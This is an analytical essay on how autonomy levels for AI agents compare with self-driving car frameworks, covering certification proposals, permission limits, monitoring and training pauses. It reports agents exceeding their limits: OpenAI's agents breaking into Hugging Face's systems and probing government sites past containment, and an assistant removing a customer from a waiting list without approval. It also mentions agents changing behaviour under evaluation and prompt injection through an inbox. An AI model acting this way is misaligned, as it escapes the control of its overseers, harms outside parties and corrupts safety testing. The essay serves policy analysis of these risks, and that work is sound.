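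Their example lists what to specify but gives no minimum number of images and no maximum share of vessels that the network may miss. A clean record from the supervised stage doesn't show that the software can work alone, as with the drone company whose pilots rescued most of its failing flights. Before removing the operator, the developer would have to find out how many of the operator's overrides prevented a collision.

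## AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task over many steps. Most use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to operate tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. If a lawn-care company told an agent to rearrange the week's bookings because of rain, the agent would check the forecast, change the calendar and write to the customers. This work is much more open-ended than that of a ship's AI lookout, which has one job, so its developer can list the vessels and weather it should recognise.

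Some frameworks for AI agents follow the example of vehicles in pairing higher autonomy with higher safety requirements. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading agents that companies build for their own use, cites SAE's driving levels as a precedent and calls for more rigorous controls at higher autonomy levels. Its own levels come from researchers at the University of Washington.

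### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Each of its five levels gives the user a different role.

| Level | User's role | How the lawn-care agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner rearranges the bookings and asks the agent for free slots |
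| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a schedule, and the owner edits it and takes over some of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the planning but asks which customers should come first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the owner can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues describe a research assistant that has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy, with only the user's role changing. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent can ask permission before each step, and a program that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised.

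Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offer some support for pairing higher autonomy with higher safety requirements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. The longest stretches of work without human intervention, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models are probably not the only cause. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

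Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit evidence in an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, and would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Evaluators would find an agent's level by first letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more help until it succeeded often enough.

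This test measures how much help an agent needs to finish a task, but it doesn't measure the harm the agent does along the way. If the lawn-care agent moved every booking correctly but sent one customer's address to another customer, it could still pass without help and count as Level 5.

The levels also give little indication of how much damage an agent could do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adds a second scale for an agent's reach. It points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approves it. For example, an email to 200 customers is just as hard to take back if the owner approved it.

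As with the US military's software categories, an agent's level doesn't reflect how well anyone supervises it. If the owner approves every request without reading it, Level 4 offers no more protection than Level 5. Feng and colleagues recognise this risk but leave open how to prevent it.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people rise as users give up control. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses tools, and above that it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

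To assess the risks, they collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values. They found that more autonomy could increase both benefit and risk for some values, such as efficiency, but judged that it mainly increases the risk for safety, privacy and security.

Mitchell and colleagues' most specific argument is about security. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent, which writes its own code, could cause breaches that developers didn't foresee. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control.

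This analysis identifies ways agents could cause harm but doesn't measure how often they do. It therefore can't show how steeply risk rises between levels of autonomy, or whether an agent is more dangerous than a person doing the same work.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one self-modifying agent's rate of unsafe completions on a benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey found that safety eroded along every path of self-modification it examined, but it leaves open whether an agent could stay safe through such changes without human input. These results support Mitchell and colleagues' concern about self-modifying agents more than a general claim about every increase in autonomy.

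Critics can also reply that human control is less useful than Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. Such a check is practical for a rare decision with enormous stakes, but if the lawn-care agent took 300 small steps and the owner spent 20 seconds on each, approving them would take an hour and 40 minutes.

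The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says human approval is often impractical and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Feng and colleagues write that users can introduce errors when they don't understand the information an agent is processing. They think a Level 5 agent may be justified in that case, or in a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world.

Mitchell and colleagues can accept most of this and still oppose full autonomy, because they ask only that people keep some control. They are less clear about what they would prohibit. A programming agent that writes and runs code, but waits for approval each time, is at the top of their scale but no higher than Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Elsewhere they describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might not cover an agent in a sealed test environment. A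 regulator who wanted to ban fully autonomous agents would have to choose between these definitions, because they cover different products.

### Capability thresholds and permissions

AI companies mostly base their strictest safeguards on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the policies it compares set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to show how its practices fit new laws, covers models released outside the company and, in some cases, internal use that carries a risk of models circumventing oversight.

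Feng and colleagues criticise thresholds that depend on whether a model can complete a task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, while another can do so only if a person clicks "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test would class the first as more dangerous, although the two pose similar risks.

Government guidance in 2026 focuses more on what an organisation allows its agents to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine" how much risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments.

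The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But even an ordinary errand can go wrong. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the change.

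According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, greater autonomy makes an agent less predictable and so more likely to make errors. The framework ties the severity of those errors to the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of actions it can take and whether those actions can be reversed. The US military's software matrix similarly combines the software's degree of control with the severity of a possible failure. An agent that summarises public web pages can therefore be highly autonomous without needing strict safeguards.

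IMDA illustrates the approach with Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos graded each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user's confirmation, subject to later audits |
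| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos pairs autonomy with safety by starting with the possible harm and then deciding how much autonomy to allow. A carmaker works in the opposite order, choosing an autonomy level and then having to meet its safety requirements. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

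However, Dayos may overestimate how much it can reverse. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an auditor can later remove the access but can't recover files the person has already copied.

Permission limits also work only if the agent can't get around them. A model that is good at breaking into computers may reach systems it wasn't given access to, so an organisation needs to know the model's capabilities to judge whether those limits will work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels for what an organisation authorises an agent to do, independent of what the agent can technically do. But for the most capable models, authorisation and capability can't be kept entirely separate, as OpenAI found in 2026.

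### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. It stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each use before allowing it to resume.

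OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour. Monitoring at this speed could stop a long intrusion from spreading further, but preventing the first harmful action would depend on isolating the agent.

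In September, OpenAI paused development for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and other use of the company's most capable models with tools. It also reported that OpenAI traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside service it should not have been able to contact. The isolation had failed again, a month after the company announced its stricter controls.

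By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume this training with stronger defences, including offline environments.

These measures raised the assurance requirement because OpenAI demanded more evidence about an environment before letting agents work in it. Better isolation and monitoring also resemble an integrity requirement, but the August measures set no limit on how often either could fail. The requirements applied before any customer could use the models. An agent can cause harm during training if its test environment has a route to the internet, whereas a carmaker can train driving software in simulation without endangering anyone on the road.

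Requiring a safety case before training begins would be one way to formalise such checks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries.

A safety case for training would be harder to write than one for a finished car, because the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The safety case might have to state how capable the model can become before the evidence no longer applies, and the developer would have to test for that level during training. For example, a case that relied on a sealed environment would no longer hold once the model became good enough at finding ways out.

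### Pausing when competitors continue

In February 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The competitive argument for this change is that a company stopping alone may fall behind less careful rivals without reducing the overall danger. OpenAI faced the same problem in August, when the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted its slowdown with Meta's haste.

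The argument has some force, but it undermines the pledge when competition is strongest. If several companies are close together and all adopt Anthropic's condition, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause. Vehicle rules avoid this problem by applying to every manufacturer. A carmaker that builds the safe stop required by UN Regulation No. 157 doesn't lose sales to a rival that leaves it out, because the rival can't get approval.

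OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop despite competition. But OpenAI paused after its agents had caused incidents, and it decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. An unconditional pledge would be most useful before an incident, when a company is under less public pressure to stop.

### Where the comparison with vehicles weakens

A driverless car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, can be as simple as certain streets in dry weather. IMDA notes that an agent with access to a computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do with them. Its owner can narrow this range by limiting its tools, but a web page or email that the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. The lawn-care agent might be allowed to use only the company's calendar and inbox, but anyone can send a message to that inbox.

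Agents can also leave their permitted environment in ways that cars don't. A sudden storm might take a car outside its domain, but a shuttle on an enclosed track won't try to open the gate. OpenAI's agents got past barriers their developers built to contain them.

There is no agreed way to stop an agent safely. Switching one off prevents further actions but may leave a job half done. If a lawn-care company's agent stops after cancelling 40 bookings but before making the new ones, 40 customers have no appointment. The developer could prevent this by having the agent make each new booking before cancelling the old one, but a different order might be safer for payments. The off switch must also stop any other agents that the first one has started.

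Current AI agents may not reliably recognise when they need a human, as a Level 3 car must. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and judged that they couldn't reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. The paper used a six-level scale on which this ability separates Level 3 from Level 2, so the scale counts an ability needed for safety as part of autonomy. By that standard, the agents had more freedom to act than their level of autonomy could support.

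Agents' safety records are hard to compare because agents have no natural unit of use like the mile for cars. Suppose two agents each cause one harmful error per 1,000 tasks, but one takes 10 steps per task and the other takes 200. Measured per step, the second looks 20 times safer, although both cause the same number of errors per task. Errors also vary in severity more than car crashes do, from a lost gym booking to a leaked customer database, so a single error rate would hide most of the variation in harm.

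Developers can test agents faster than self-driving cars. A developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If each task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in five hours. Waymo needed years to collect comparable evidence on serious crashes.

That evidence is valid only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in testing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. If they do, even millions of successful tests could give a misleading error rate. Test results can also mislead because attackers choose the inputs most likely to make an agent fail. An agent that mishandles only 1 in 10,000 ordinary emails could mishandle every email from an attacker who has found wording that makes it fail.
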